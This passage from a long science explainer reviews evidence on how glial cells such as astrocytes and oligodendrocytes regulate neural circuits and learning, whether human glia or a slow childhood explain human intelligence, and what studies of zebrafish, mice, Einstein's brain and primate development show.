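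Support and signalling also overlap. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* describes how norepinephrine, a transmitter the brain releases when an animal is alert or alarmed, makes astrocytes in the hippocampus release lactate. Neurons burn this lactate as fuel while a memory forms, so the timing of the fuel supply depends on what the animal is experiencing.

### The dispute over gliotransmission

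Neuroscientists broadly agree that transmitters raise calcium in astrocytes. They disagree about whether, in a healthy brain under natural conditions, astrocytes then release transmitters of their own, a process called gliotransmission.

Much of the early evidence came from artificially stimulating the cells. *Astrocytic modulation of excitatory synaptic signaling in a mouse model* reports that applying a voltage to an astrocyte, or using light to release calcium inside it, increased the signals arriving at nearby neurons, but calls both methods non-physiological. Gentler methods often had no effect. *Volume transmission signalling via astrocytes* describes experiments on mice whose astrocytes carried a foreign receptor, which let researchers raise calcium in those cells alone. Doing so barely changed excitatory synapses in slices of hippocampus.

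The result hardest to reconcile with gliotransmission came from mice without IP3R2, the calcium channel in step 3. Petravicz, Boyt and McCarthy (2014) deleted it from astrocytes and tested the mice on movement, anxiety and learning, including how well they learned to find a hidden platform in a pool of water. The mice behaved much like normal ones. The paper's title gives the conclusion, *Astrocyte IP3R2-dependent Ca2+ signaling is not a major modulator of neuronal processes governing behavior*. If everyday learning relied heavily on the loop, breaking the loop at step 3 should have visibly impaired it.

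Defenders of the loop found that the mice still had some astrocyte signals. Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Ca2+ signaling in astrocytes from Ip3r2−/− mice*, saw plenty of calcium activity in the cells' fine branches, the parts closest to synapses. The fast responses that Stobart and colleagues recorded were also largely independent of the channel. Some deficits also took longer to appear. Pinto-Duarte and colleagues (2019), in *Impairments in remote memory caused by the lack of Type 2 IP3 receptors*, reported that mice without the channel learned normally but remembered less well some weeks later.

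De Ceglia and colleagues (2023) offered a reason for the long-running disagreement between laboratories. In *Specialized astrocytes mediate glutamatergic gliotransmission in the CNS*, they identified a minority of astrocytes with the machinery to release glutamate quickly, so an experiment's result could depend on which cells it sampled. The knockout mice are still evidence against any claim that the IP3R2 pathway is indispensable from moment to moment, but they are much weaker evidence on whether astrocytes matter in particular situations, such as when an animal is alarmed or keeps failing at something.

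### Zebrafish that give up

Experiments on young zebrafish avoid the objection about artificial stimulation, because the animal's own behaviour triggers the loop. The fish are nearly transparent, so researchers can watch calcium levels across most of the brain while the fish behave.

Mu and colleagues (2019), in *Glia Accumulate Evidence that Actions Are Futile and Suppress Unsuccessful Behavior*, held fish in place and projected moving stripes beneath them. A fish that sees the stripes drift forward swims to keep up. Normally the stripes responded to each swim as if the fish had really moved. The researchers then switched this feedback off, so swimming no longer affected what the fish saw. The fish struggled harder for a while and then stopped for tens of seconds. Neurons that release norepinephrine fired when attempts failed, and calcium built up in radial astroglia, the fish's equivalent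 of astrocytes. When the researchers activated these glia directly, the fish stopped swimming, and when they disrupted the glia's activity, the fish gave up less readily.

Chen, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Norepinephrine changes behavioral state through astroglial purinergic signaling*, worked out how glia make the fish stop swimming. They first gave fish a drug that blocks the norepinephrine receptor that triggers the rise in glial calcium. These fish still struggled harder when swimming failed, but they gave up less. Norepinephrine therefore increases effort quickly without the rise in glial calcium, but needs that rise to suppress swimming later.

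A fluorescent sensor then showed ATP rising around the glia just after their calcium rose. ATP is best known as the fuel inside cells, but outside them it can act as a signal. Enzymes in the fluid between cells convert it to adenosine, which excites hindbrain neurons that suppress swimming. Fish gave up less when the team blocked one of these enzymes or used caffeine to block adenosine receptors. Releasing extra ATP with a flash of ultraviolet light made the fish give up sooner.

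Drugs such as caffeine reach every cell, so these results alone do not prove that the ATP came from glia. To test this, Chen and colleagues bred fish whose glia, and no other cells, carried an extra pump that removes calcium. Less ATP appeared during failed swims, and the fish stayed passive for a shorter time. Activating the glia also raised ATP when a drug had silenced the neurons. The groups were small, often four to seven fish for the sensor recordings and about fifteen for behaviour, but the separate methods gave consistent results. These experiments are the best evidence so far that glia release a signal under natural conditions and that the signal changes an animal's behaviour.

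### Norepinephrine in mice and flies

*Science* published the fish study in May 2025 together with two others. One of them, *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, preprint 2024), found a very similar pathway in mice.

Norepinephrine weakens synapses in slices of mouse hippocampus, and for decades most neuroscientists assumed that it did so by acting on neurons. Lefton and colleagues tested this by deleting the relevant receptor from one cell type at a time. Norepinephrine weakened the synapses as much as before when they deleted the receptor from neurons, but no longer weakened them when they deleted it from astrocytes. They also reduced the astrocytes' calcium responses without altering the receptor. One method cut the response by about 75%, and the synapses then weakened only 21% as much as usual.

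As in the fish, the signal from astrocyte to neuron was adenosine made from ATP. Adenosine acts on the end of the axon, making it less likely to release transmitter when a spike arrives. Norepinephrine did not weaken synapses in slices from mice that lacked the last enzyme needed to convert ATP to adenosine, but adenosine added directly still did. When the researchers used light to make norepinephrine fibres fire once a second, the synapses weakened within 20 seconds and recovered within two minutes of the light going off.

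The team worked with brain slices, so they could not observe behaviour, and they tested only one type of synapse. Their result is also hard to reconcile with the findings from the knockout mice. The receptor that Lefton and colleagues deleted normally raises calcium through IP3, the same route that Petravicz and colleagues had disrupted with so little effect. Perhaps calm mice in standard tests seldom need this pathway, or brains that develop without the channel compensate for its absence.

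The remaining *Science* paper is *GPCR signaling gates astrocyte responsiveness to neurotransmitters and control of neuronal activity* (Guttenplan et al., 2025). In fruit flies, astrocytes did not respond to some neurotransmitters until exposed to tyramine, a chemical relative of norepinephrine. Norepinephrine had a comparable effect on rat astrocytes. An astrocyte may therefore respond to the same activity in nearby neurons when the animal is aroused but not when it is calm.

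### Astrocytes and memory

A cell that changes how strongly synapses work doesn't necessarily store memories. To find cells that might, neuroscientists often look for those that have switched on c-Fos, a gene that becomes active in cells that have recently been very active. Neurons that switch it on during learning and fire again during recall are known as an engram, and most researchers regard them as the physical trace of the memory. Two recent studies in *Nature* looked for something similar in astrocytes.

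Williamson and colleagues (2024) gave mice mild foot shocks in a chamber, and the mice later froze when put back in it. An hour and a half after the shocks, 2 to 3% of the astrocytes in the hippocampus had switched on the gene c-Fos, according to The Transmitter's *Astrocytes star in memory storage, recall*. The team labelled these cells and later activated them in a chamber where the mice had never been shocked, and the mice froze. Activating other astrocytes had no effect.

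The researchers also deleted a gene called NFIA from the labelled astrocytes. The mice could no longer recall the shocks but, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *Brain stars hold our memories*, could still recall other things. The college, where the team works, concludes that astrocytes "also store memories". That is doubtful, because the fear memory came back when the team activated the engram neurons directly in mice with the deletion. The memory had survived in the neurons, but the mice had lost the normal way of reaching it. The labelled astrocytes sit close to engram synapses, so they could affect one memory and spare others because of where they are. Sheena Josselyn, a memory researcher who was not involved, compared them to a pointing device that shows where the engram is.

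Dewa, Kaseda and colleagues (2025), in *The astrocytic ensemble acts as a multiday trace to stabilize memory*, got a different result at the learning stage. They let mice get used to the chamber for three days before shocking them. Astrocytes produced hardly any more c-Fos after the shocks than after time in the chamber alone, but they produced a lot when the mice returned the next day, especially in the amygdala, a region important for fear. Without the three days of familiarisation, astrocytes in the hippocampus did produce c-Fos after the shocks. Some of the astrocytes that Williamson and colleagues labelled may therefore have been responding to an unfamiliar place.

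After the shocks, astrocytes in the amygdala made more norepinephrine receptors, which explains the delay. One type roughly doubled for up to three days and returned to normal within two weeks. During that period, the astrocytes could respond strongly if norepinephrine arrived while nearby neurons were active. The team tested this by stimulating neurons artificially. Many astrocytes switched on c-Fos when the amygdala neurons and the norepinephrine neurons fired together, but few did when only one group fired.

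Dewa and colleagues then suppressed signalling in the astrocytes that had responded to the first return visit. On the next visit these mice froze less, while control mice froze as much as before. In other mice they added norepinephrine receptors, which roughly tripled the number of responding astrocytes. The first recall was unchanged, but after a single shock these mice froze more than controls on the second visit, and after three shocks they also froze more in a different chamber. The memory had become stronger and less precise, as one would expect if astrocytes control how firmly a memory is kept. If they held its details, the memory should have become more accurate, or at least no less so. The researchers conclude that the astrocytes may not encode the specifics of an experience as neurons do.

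Marta Navarrete of the Cajal Neuroscience Center goes further, arguing that memory traces include an "astroengram" (Brzostowicki, 2026, *Are parts of the memory trace found in the 'astroengram?'*). Her group trained mice to get sugar water from two dispensers and labelled the astrocytes that were active as they learned. Reactivating those astrocytes strengthened each mouse's preference for its favourite dispenser, and silencing them weakened it. Jun Nagai, who led the study by Dewa and colleagues, thinks it is too early to include astrocytes in the engram. The evidence for neurons is stronger. In 2009 Josselyn's group erased a fear memory by destroying the neurons it had recruited, while destroying a similar number of other neurons left it intact.

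Ciaran Murphy-Royal of the University of Montreal suspects that some apparent effects on memory are really effects on mood. When his group reduced the receptors for stress signals on astrocytes in the amygdala, mice became so fearless that they peered over the edge of a raised platform. If astrocytes help to set how frightened an animal is, activating them might make it freeze without reminding it of anything. This objection applies less to Navarrete's experiment because it used a reward, though a general change in motivation could also alter how strongly a mouse prefers one dispenser.

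### New myelin for new skills

Oligodendrocytes affect learning in a different way, by producing myelin. McKenzie and colleagues (2014), in *Motor skill learning requires active central myelination*, gave mice a running wheel with unevenly spaced rungs, which takes practice to use at speed. In some adult mice, they had deleted a gene that immature cells need to become working oligodendrocytes. These mice kept their existing myelin but could make very little more, and they were worse than normal mice at mastering the wheel. Mice that had learned to use the wheel before the gene was deleted ran as well as normal mice when they got it back, so the deletion had impaired learning rather than running itself.

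In *Rapid production of new oligodendrocytes is required in the earliest stages of motor-skill learning*, Xiao and colleagues (2016) found that mice without the gene fell behind within only two or three hours of first using the wheel. Over about the same period, young oligodendrocytes began to appear faster in normal mice. These new cells may help learning by adding myelin that adjusts when signals arrive, so that spikes from different places reach a neuron together, or by helping to feed busy axons. In either case, learning changes glia as well as synapses.

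### Regulation without detailed content

Strong evidence now shows that glia regulate neural circuits and affect behaviour, so the old description of them as mere support cells is wrong. But no experiment has shown that they carry fast, detailed information as neurons do.

One reason to doubt that glia process information is that they respond slowly. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed photographs at people for 20 milliseconds and asked whether each contained an animal. Brain activity differed between pictures with and without animals after about 150 milliseconds. The fastest known calcium responses in astrocytes begin some 120 milliseconds after the neurons respond, and would still have to affect a synapse. Astrocytes can influence how alert someone is when the picture appears, but they are probably too slow to help recognise the animal.

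The signals found so far also seem to carry little information. In the zebrafish, neurons detect that a swim has failed, and glia add up the failures until there are enough to make the fish stop. Adding up evidence over time is a computation, so these glia do process information, but the result is closer to a running total than to a description of what went wrong. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Once Thought To Support Neurons, Astrocytes Turn Out To Be in Charge* (2026), goes well beyond this evidence.

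Researchers might still find richer signals, because an astrocyte's fine branches can be active separately and, according to Vasile and colleagues, one rodent astrocyte covers 20,000 to 120,000 synapses. Current tools mostly switch whole cells on or off for hours or longer. A direct test of whether astrocytes hold memories would activate a labelled group while silencing the engram neurons around them, but Nagai told Brzostowicki that no tool yet has good enough timing. Murphy-Royal doubts that even this test would settle the question, because a mouse will not freeze if the neurons that make it freeze are silent, whatever its astrocytes contain.

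## Do human glia explain human intelligence?

Even if glia only regulate neurons, people might owe some of their intelligence to having more glia than other animals, or a better kind. For decades, the usual argument was that glia far outnumber neurons. Textbooks and popular books reported ten glial cells for every neuron in the human brain, and many readers assumed that this explained human thought.

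### The ten-to-one figure

Neuroscientists believed for about half a century that the human brain had 100 billion neurons and a trillion glia, according to *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (von Bartheld, Bahney and Herculano-Houzel, 2016). In BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?*, Suzana Herculano-Houzel recalls that when she asked colleagues who had counted the cells, nobody knew. She searched the literature and found that "everybody thought that everybody else had already figured this out".

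The modern count of about 86 billion neurons and nearly as many other cells comes from Frederico Azevedo, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2009), who used her dissolving technique on the brains of four men. The other cells include both glia and the cells that line blood vessels, so there is slightly less than one glial cell per neuron.

Von Bartheld and colleagues re-examined anatomists' older counts from stained slices and found that these had always supported a glia-to-neuron ratio of about one to one, with between 40 and 130 billion glia. *Layer-specific cellular composition of mouse primary somatosensory and human temporal cortex* notes that researchers were already using a forerunner of the new technique in the 1950s, counting nuclei from homogenised brain tissue.

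The number of neurons is less certain than people usually suggest. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that it could be between 61 and 99 billion. But even the lowest neuron count and the highest estimate for glia give only about two glia per neuron.

The idea that glia control neurons is almost as old as the inflated figure. Verkhratsky and Butt (2018), in *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Glial Numbers Legend*, quote a theory that Robert Galambos published in 1961, in which "neurons in large part merely execute the instructions glia give them". The corrected count removes one reason to believe Galambos's theory, though it doesn't refute it.

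### Why the ratio varies

The ratio of glia to neurons varies widely between brain regions. Vasile and colleagues report 0.23 glia per neuron in the human cerebellum and 1.4 in the cortex. Two areas of the visual cortex have ratios of 0.6 and 1. Azevedo's team found about eleven non-neuronal cells per neuron in the brainstem and other deep structures, so the popular figure is roughly right for a small part of the brain.

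Most of this variation comes from neuron size. Glia vary much less in size than neurons, and a given volume of tissue holds a fairly steady number of glia. Suppose a small cube of brain contains 100 neurons and 100 glia. If the neurons were twice as large, only about 50 would fit, and the ratio of glia to neurons would rise from one to two with no extra glia. *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex* describes this relationship between the ratio and neuron density. The cerebellum has a low ratio because most of its neurons are tiny.

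The ratio of glia to neurons does not consistently rise with intelligence across species. It is about 0.2 in the roundworm *C. elegans*, 0.4 in the rat cortex and 1.4 in the human cortex, but Vasile and colleagues also cite studies of elephant and whale brain tissue in which glia made up about 80% of the cells, or four for every neuron. Large brains tend to have large, widely spaced neurons, which are associated with a high ratio.

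Chet Sherwood and colleagues (2006) counted cells in part of the prefrontal cortex in humans and 17 species of monkeys and apes. Humans had more glia per neuron than chimpanzees, but not significantly more than expected for a primate with such a large brain. Glia could still set humans apart from apes in some way other than their number.

### Einstein's brain

The best-known evidence linking glia to genius comes from Albert Einstein's brain. Thomas Harvey, the pathologist who removed it in 1955, later gave pieces to the anatomist Marian Diamond. In *On the Brain of a Scientist* (1985), Diamond, Harvey and two colleagues counted neurons and glia in four samples, one from the prefrontal and one from the parietal cortex on each side. They compared the counts with those from 11 men who had died of diseases that did not affect the brain.

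In the left parietal sample, Einstein had 1.12 neurons per glial cell, while the other men averaged 1.94. The claim that he had 73% more glia per neuron than ordinary people comes from this comparison. The difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 5% of the time. There was no significant difference in the other three samples.

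If Einstein's brain was ordinary and the tests on the four samples were independent, the probability of at least one result significant at the 5% level was 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. The true figure was probably higher, because Diamond's team also analysed astrocytes and oligodendrocytes separately. The psychologist Terence Hines made the number of tests one of his objections in *Neuromythology of Einstein's Brain* (2014).

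The comparison group was also a poor match. Einstein died at 76, while the other men were aged 47 to 80, with an average of 64. The ratio of glia to neurons can change with age, and it rises when neurons die, even if no glia are added. Nobody knew how intelligent the other men had been. Any individual will differ from the average of 11 others in some respect, so a convincing study would need the brains of many outstanding scientists.

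Even if the difference was real, Einstein's decades of hard thinking might have caused it. Diamond had earlier found that rats gained glia when she kept them in cages with toys and companions.

### Larger astrocytes

A better argument rests on what human astrocytes look like. Nancy Ann Oberheim and colleagues (2009) examined human tissue and compared the commonest type of astrocyte in the cortex with the same type in rodents. Vasile and colleagues report these measurements:

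| | Rodent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter of the area one cell covers | 56 micrometres | 142.6 micrometres |
| Number of main branches | 3.75 | 37.5 |
| Length of branches | 37.2 micrometres | 97.9 micrometres |
| Estimated synapses covered by one cell | 20,000 to 120,000 | 270,000 to 2 million |

Oberheim's team estimated, rather than counted, the two million synapses around a human astrocyte. The cell has 2.55 times the diameter of a rodent astrocyte, and so about 16.5 times the volume, while synapses are about equally dense in human and rodent brains. One human astrocyte may therefore coordinate a much larger group of synapses. But each synapse doesn't necessarily have more astrocyte around it, because a given volume of human cortex needs fewer of these large cells to fill it.

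Humans also have two kinds of astrocyte that rodents lack. One sits near the surface of the cortex and sends fibres about a millimetre long down through several layers. The other lies in the deep layers and has long fibres with regularly spaced swellings. Nobody knows what either kind does, though Oberheim's team suggested that they carry signals over long distances.

Neither kind is unique to humans. Monkeys have fewer of the first kind than humans do. Chimpanzees have both, but their cells of the second kind are smaller and less complex than human ones. Cells that human ancestors already shared with other apes thus seem to have become larger and more complex, and this change may simply have accompanied the growth of the brain.

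### Mice with human glia

Xiaoning Han and colleagues (2013), working with Maiken Nedergaard and Steven Goldman at the University of Rochester, tested whether human glia can improve learning. They isolated human glial progenitors, immature cells that can develop into astrocytes or oligodendrocytes, and labeled them with a fluorescent marker. They injected the cells into the brains of newborn mice whose defective immune systems would not reject them.

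By the time the mice were adults, the human cells had spread through the cortex and hippocampus. Davila, Thibault and colleagues (2013) explain in *Recent molecular approaches to understanding astrocyte function in vivo* that the astrocytes among these cells kept their human size and shape and connected directly with the mouse's own astrocytes. Calcium signals travelled through the human astrocytes about three times as fast as through mouse astrocytes.

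Long-term potentiation was also larger and lasted longer in slices of hippocampus from mice with human glia. In this effect, which neuroscientists regard as one basis of memory, a synapse can stay stronger for hours or longer after a burst of strong activity. Han's team traced the improvement to TNF-alpha, a signalling molecule that also takes part in inflammation. TNF-alpha made the mouse neurons put more glutamate receptors into their synapses, so the same amount of glutamate had a larger effect.

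HuffPost's *Mouse-Human Brain Mashup Makes Mice Smarter, May Help Explain How We Evolved* (2013) reports that the mice learned to fear a sound or place after a single electric shock there or with that sound. They still showed this fear three days later, while ordinary mice given the same treatment had not learned it at all. They also mastered a maze in about half the time ordinary mice needed, and more readily noticed when a familiar object had moved.

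The surgery or the extra young cells might have caused such gains. To test this, Han's team grafted mouse glial progenitors into other mice. These animals learned no better than mice without a graft, and Spitzer, Agathou and Karadottir (2013) point out in *Clever glia* that the mice with human cells outperformed both groups. Something about the human cells must therefore have caused the improvement.

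The astrocytes may not have caused the benefit. Many of the grafted cells never matured, and Davila and colleagues wanted further work to establish whether these progenitors had contributed. They also wondered whether human astrocytes with long, beaded fibres had grown in the hippocampus, where they might not normally occur. If so, some of the benefit could have come from an arrangement found in neither species.

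### From mice to people

Spitzer and colleagues asked, "are glial cells the ones we owe our intelligence to after all?" Han's experiment cannot settle this because it compared human cells only with mouse cells, a limitation it shares with the comparison of human and rat neurons. Chimpanzee glia are also large and complex, and might improve a mouse's learning just as much. Grafting chimpanzee progenitors into mice would be the obvious test.

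The mice also only learned mouse tasks faster, which is far from learning language or mathematics. Neuroscientists have produced fast-learning mice by other means, including altering single genes, and nobody concludes that each of those genes is the source of human intelligence.

Later grafting studies have mostly addressed other questions. Windrem, Schanz and colleagues, in *A competitive advantage by neonatally engrafted human glial progenitors*, found that the human cells keep multiplying and gradually replace the mouse's own glia throughout the forebrain. Researchers have since used such mice to study the role of glia in Huntington's disease and childhood-onset schizophrenia, according to *An Overview of Astrocyte Responses in Genetically Induced Alzheimer's Disease Mouse Models*. Nine years after Han's experiment, a review by Bigarreau, Rouach and colleagues (2022), *Modeling and Targeting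 Neuroglial Interactions with Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Models*, still found very little data on what human glia do in healthy conditions.

A later result shows how hard these mice are to interpret. In *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice* (2022), Jäntti, Oksanen and colleagues grew glial progenitors from human stem cells with a mutation that causes early-onset Alzheimer's disease. They injected these cells into newborn mice and gave other mice matching cells without the mutation. The two groups behaved alike at 8 and 12 months. At 16 months, males with the mutant cells had better spatial learning and memory than males with the healthy cells.

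Mice that received human cells with the mutation improved, even though the mutation destroys people's memories and does not make them clever. Fewer of the mutant cells had settled in one region of the cortex, and Jäntti and colleagues suspect that several factors together caused the improvement. Whatever the cause, a human cell can help a mouse for reasons unrelated to what it does in a person.

### When more plasticity impairs learning

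Han's mice learned faster because their synapses strengthened more easily, but easily changed synapses can also make learning worse. In *A saturation hypothesis to explain both enhanced and impaired learning*, Nguyen-Vu, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied mice that lack two immune-system proteins and whose synapses weaken more easily in certain parts of the cerebellum's circuitry. This weakening is also a form of plasticity. The researchers trained the reflex that keeps the view steady by turning the eyes in the opposite direction to the head.

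The altered mice were worse than normal mice at learning to make this reflex stronger. But after suitable preliminary training, they learned better than normal mice. Nguyen-Vu and colleagues propose that ordinary activity had already weakened so many synapses that few were left to change during learning, and that the preliminary training restored them.

To test this idea, they used light in normal mice to stimulate the nerve fibres that trigger the weakening. After half an hour of stimulation, these mice also had trouble learning to strengthen the reflex. Several days later, the mice learned it normally.

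The synapses in Han's experiment were in a different part of the brain and became stronger rather than weaker, so they may not have the same problem. But the mice had only a few short lessons, and quick changes mostly help with those. People have to keep skills and memories for decades while learning new ones, which might be harder if their synapses changed as readily as possible.

### Glia and reasoning in people

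Direct evidence from people is scarce because researchers can seldom examine living brain tissue. But surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes remove part of the hippocampus, and patients take psychological tests beforehand. In *An age-related decline in human fluid intelligence corresponds with immature astroglia prevalence*, Ammothumkandy, Corona and colleagues (2026) counted abnormal, immature astroglia in the tissue of 29 such patients. For 19 patients, they could compare the counts with scores on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual-pattern test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

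Patients with more of these cells tended to have lower scores. The correlation was statistically significant in two of the three layers of tissue examined, but in neither after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Older patients had lower scores and, in one layer, more of the abnormal cells. When the researchers took age into account, the cell counts no longer significantly predicted the scores. Nine of the 19 patients had the operation more than a year after the test.

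The University of Southern California's announcement, *Immature brain support cells may be linked to human age-related cognitive decline* (2026), presents the cells as a possible target for treating mental decline in ageing people generally. The paper leaves open whether the cells build up in normal ageing, and whether they cause the decline or result from it. Ammothumkandy and colleagues had found none in the healthy brains they examined earlier. If the cells turn out to cause harm, that would show that diseased glia can impair reasoning, as a failing heart can, but not that healthy human glia make people better at reasoning than apes.

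Genetic studies avoid the problem of tiny samples. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) compared DNA with intelligence test scores in 269,867 people and looked at where the associated genes are most active. The strongest links were with particular types of neurons, including the pyramidal neurons of the hippocampus. But such studies can detect only genes that vary between people, so they would miss a change in glia that all humans share and chimpanzees lack.

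## Why do humans take so long to grow up, and does it make them smarter?

Human brains also take longer to develop than those of other apes. People need almost 20 years to grow up, longer than any other great ape, according to *Development of foraging skills in two orangutan populations*. Some biologists think this slowness helps make people intelligent, because a brain that stays plastic for longer can learn more. Others think the slowness is mainly a side effect of a large brain, which takes a long time to build.

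### The timetable of brain development

*The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* (Gómez-Robles, Nicolaou and colleagues, 2023) cites studies that put a newborn human's brain at 20 to 30% of its adult size and a newborn chimpanzee's at 35 to 40%. Over the next few years, the human brain grows faster than the chimpanzee's. Humans seem to get their large brains from this early burst rather than from a longer period of growth. The brain's connections take longer to develop.

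Part of that work is pruning, the removal of surplus synapses. *Dendritic Spine Initiation in Brain Development, Learning and Diseases* describes synapse counts from the frontal cortex of 21 people who had died at ages from birth to 90. Synapses were densest at one to two years, about 50% above the adult average, and then became sparser until about age 16. Most excitatory synapses sit on dendritic spines, which are small bumps on dendrites. In the prefrontal cortex, spine counts peak at about age three and pruning continues into the twenties, according to *Postnatal development of layer III pyramidal cells*.

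Researchers disagree about whether chimpanzees do this sooner. Liu, Somel and colleagues (2012), in *Extension of cortical synaptic development distinguishes humans from chimpanzees and macaques*, measured how active thousands of genes were in brain tissue from the three species. In the prefrontal cortex, a group of genes involved in synapses was most active at about age five in humans, but before the age of one in chimpanzees and macaques. Humans generally develop later, reaching sexual maturity at 13 or 14, compared with 8 or 9 in chimpanzees. But the delay in these genes was larger than expected from that general difference, and the same genes showed no such delay in the cerebellum.

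A study reprinted in *In the Light of Evolution* (2014) instead counted synapses in several areas of the chimpanzee cortex and found that they were densest at three to five years of age, no earlier than in humans. It concluded that the long early period of plasticity evolved before humans and chimpanzees separated. Liu's team had also checked their result under an electron microscope, so the difference between measuring gene activity and counting synapses doesn't fully explain the conflict. Young chimpanzee brains are rare, and data from a few more could change the findings.

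The evidence that humans are slow to add myelin is more consistent. *Prolonged myelination in human neocortical evolution* (Miller, Duka and colleagues, 2012) reports that myelin in the chimpanzee cortex keeps increasing until about sexual maturity, while in humans it increases into the twenties or later. *Humans have a longer period of cortical maturation across depth and hierarchy* (Nishio, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared MRI scans of 1,730 people aged 5 to 36 with scans of 33 young macaques. The study used a measure that rises with myelin, though it also reflects iron, glia and the density of dendrites. More than 70% of the macaques' cortical regions had stopped changing by age three, when a macaque is roughly as mature as a 12-year-old child. In people, fewer than half of the regions for sensation and movement had stopped changing by age 36, and only 20% of the association regions,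 which combine information from the rest of the cortex.

Neoteny therefore occurs in parts of the human brain. Somel, Franz and colleagues (2009), in *Transcriptional neoteny in the human brain*, tested how far it extends. They measured gene activity in the prefrontal cortex of 39 humans, 14 chimpanzees and 9 macaques of different ages. When a gene's activity followed a similar course in humans and chimpanzees but at different ages, they used the macaques to work out which species' timing had changed.

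Somel and colleagues could classify 299 genes in this way. In 38% of them, humans had become slower, so that an adult human resembled a younger chimpanzee. The other possibilities (faster in humans, slower in chimpanzees, faster in chimpanzees) each accounted for 15 to 25%. A second set of samples, from a different part of the prefrontal cortex, also had an excess of delayed human genes. But the delayed genes made up only about 4% of all genes tested. The true share is probably higher because the method misses many real shifts, but the researchers could still rule out a delay in the whole prefrontal cortex. The delayed genes differed most between the species around age ten, as children approach puberty.

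### What sets the pace of a human neuron

Human neurons mature slowly even in another animal's brain. *An epigenetic barrier sets the timing of human neuronal maturation* (Ciceri, Baggiolini and colleagues, 2024) reports that human cortical neurons transplanted into mice take nine months to develop adult shapes and connections, while transplanted mouse neurons take four weeks. Much of the timing must therefore come from inside the cell. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* describes a closer comparison, between transplanted human and chimpanzee neurons. The human dendrites grew more slowly at first but ended up more complex.

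Ciceri and colleagues looked for the clock in human neurons grown from stem cells. They made the neurons in each dish form at almost the same time, so they were all the same age, and followed them for 100 days. As the neurons matured, they gradually made less of certain epigenetic regulators. These are proteins that make genes easier or harder to use by changing how the cell packages its DNA, without altering the DNA sequence.

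The team then disabled 21 genes one at a time, most of which encode such regulators. In 12 cases the young neurons produced larger bursts of calcium, a sign of greater maturity. One of the most important regulators was EZH2, which places a chemical mark on genes that a mature neuron needs. The mark keeps these genes switched off but ready for use.

EZH2 slows a neuron's maturation by acting before the neuron forms. Ciceri and colleagues gave an EZH2-blocking drug to the dividing human cells that produce neurons, then washed it out before any neurons formed. The resulting neurons matured early. At day 35, the activity of their maturation genes resembled that of untreated neurons at day 50. The drug had only a mild effect on mouse neurons, which contain less of the RNA from which cells make EZH2. This would be expected if mice have a weaker barrier to maturation. The researchers call some of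 the mouse results preliminary, and the drug also switched on genes that normal maturation does not.

A cell's energy supply affects the pace too. Mitochondria, the structures that use oxygen to release energy from food, are less active in human neurons than in mouse neurons at the same stage. *Neurogenesis in primates versus rodents and the value of non-human primate models* reports that Ryohei Iwata and colleagues (2023) made human neurons mature faster by raising this activity, both in a dish and after transplantation, and made mouse neurons mature more slowly by lowering it. Nobody yet knows how the mitochondria and the epigenetic barrier affect each other.

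Humans also have extra copies of the gene SRGAP2, while other primates have only the original. The original gene helps synapses mature, and the human copies interfere with it, so synapses and spines take longer to develop. In *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys*, researchers gave monkeys one of these copies, SRGAP2C. Of 580 genes whose activity changed over development and differed from that in ordinary monkeys, 186 became active late, in a pattern that resembles the human delay.

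These experiments show that cells can control how fast they mature, and that changes to particular genes can slow them down. They measured how quickly neurons mature, so they don't show whether a brain made of slower-maturing neurons ends up more intelligent.

### Why a long childhood might have evolved

A long childhood exposes the young to more danger, but it may be worth the risk because it gives them more time to learn. Human children depend on many skills that earlier generations worked out, and a brain that finishes developing early might fix its connections before it has learned those skills. Somel and colleagues suggest that the delayed genes may keep the prefrontal cortex plastic for longer, giving people more time to gain knowledge.

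Another explanation is that the child's brain leaves too little energy for the body to grow quickly. An adult's brain uses nearly 20% of the energy the body consumes at rest, while a young child's uses more than 40%, according to *Mitochondria in the Central Nervous System in Health and Disease*. The anthropologist Christopher Kuzawa has argued that children's bodies therefore grow slowly until the brain's demand falls. On this view, childhood would be long even if children had nothing to learn, though they could still use the time to learn.

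Large brains may also make up for slow development by helping the young survive. Song and van Schaik (2025), in *Slowly but Surely*, studied wild populations of 18 primate species. Species with larger brains matured later, but more of their young survived, and this advantage appeared in the first year. Infants that young can do little to protect themselves, so Song and van Schaik attribute the higher survival to better parental care.

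Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, proposed a theory of how human intelligence evolved through parental care. Large-brained babies must be born early, before their heads grow too big. Babies born early are helpless, so they need intelligent parents. Intelligent parents need large brains and therefore have large-brained babies, which must be born earlier still.

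Their model describes this loop with three equations. R is the adult head radius in centimetres, T is the time from conception to birth in months, and I is the parents' intelligence:

Head radius x months after conception: g(x) = R × exp(−37.1 × exp(−0.42x))

Chance of surviving birth: 1 / (1 + exp(g(T) − 5.48))

Chance of surviving childhood: exp(−γM / I)

A typical newborn's head radius is 5.48 centimetres, and survival at birth falls quickly once the head exceeds that. M is the number of months from birth until the head reaches 99% of its adult size, and γ sets how dangerous childhood is. Doubling the parents' intelligence halves the rate at which children die.

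Multiplying the two probabilities gives a child's chance of growing up. With γ at 0.4, and with intelligence equal to the adult head radius, the equations give these values:

| Adult head radius | Birth at 9 months | Birth at 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 cm | 36% | 44% |
| 8.4 cm | 52% | 17% |

A large-headed species has more capable parents, but large heads make late birth deadly, so it does better than a small-headed species when birth comes early and worse when birth comes late. Early birth and large brains therefore favour each other. Piantadosi and Kidd simulated populations of 1,000 individuals for 100 generations. Populations that began with large enough brains and early enough births moved towards even larger brains and earlier births, while those with late births tended towards smaller brains.

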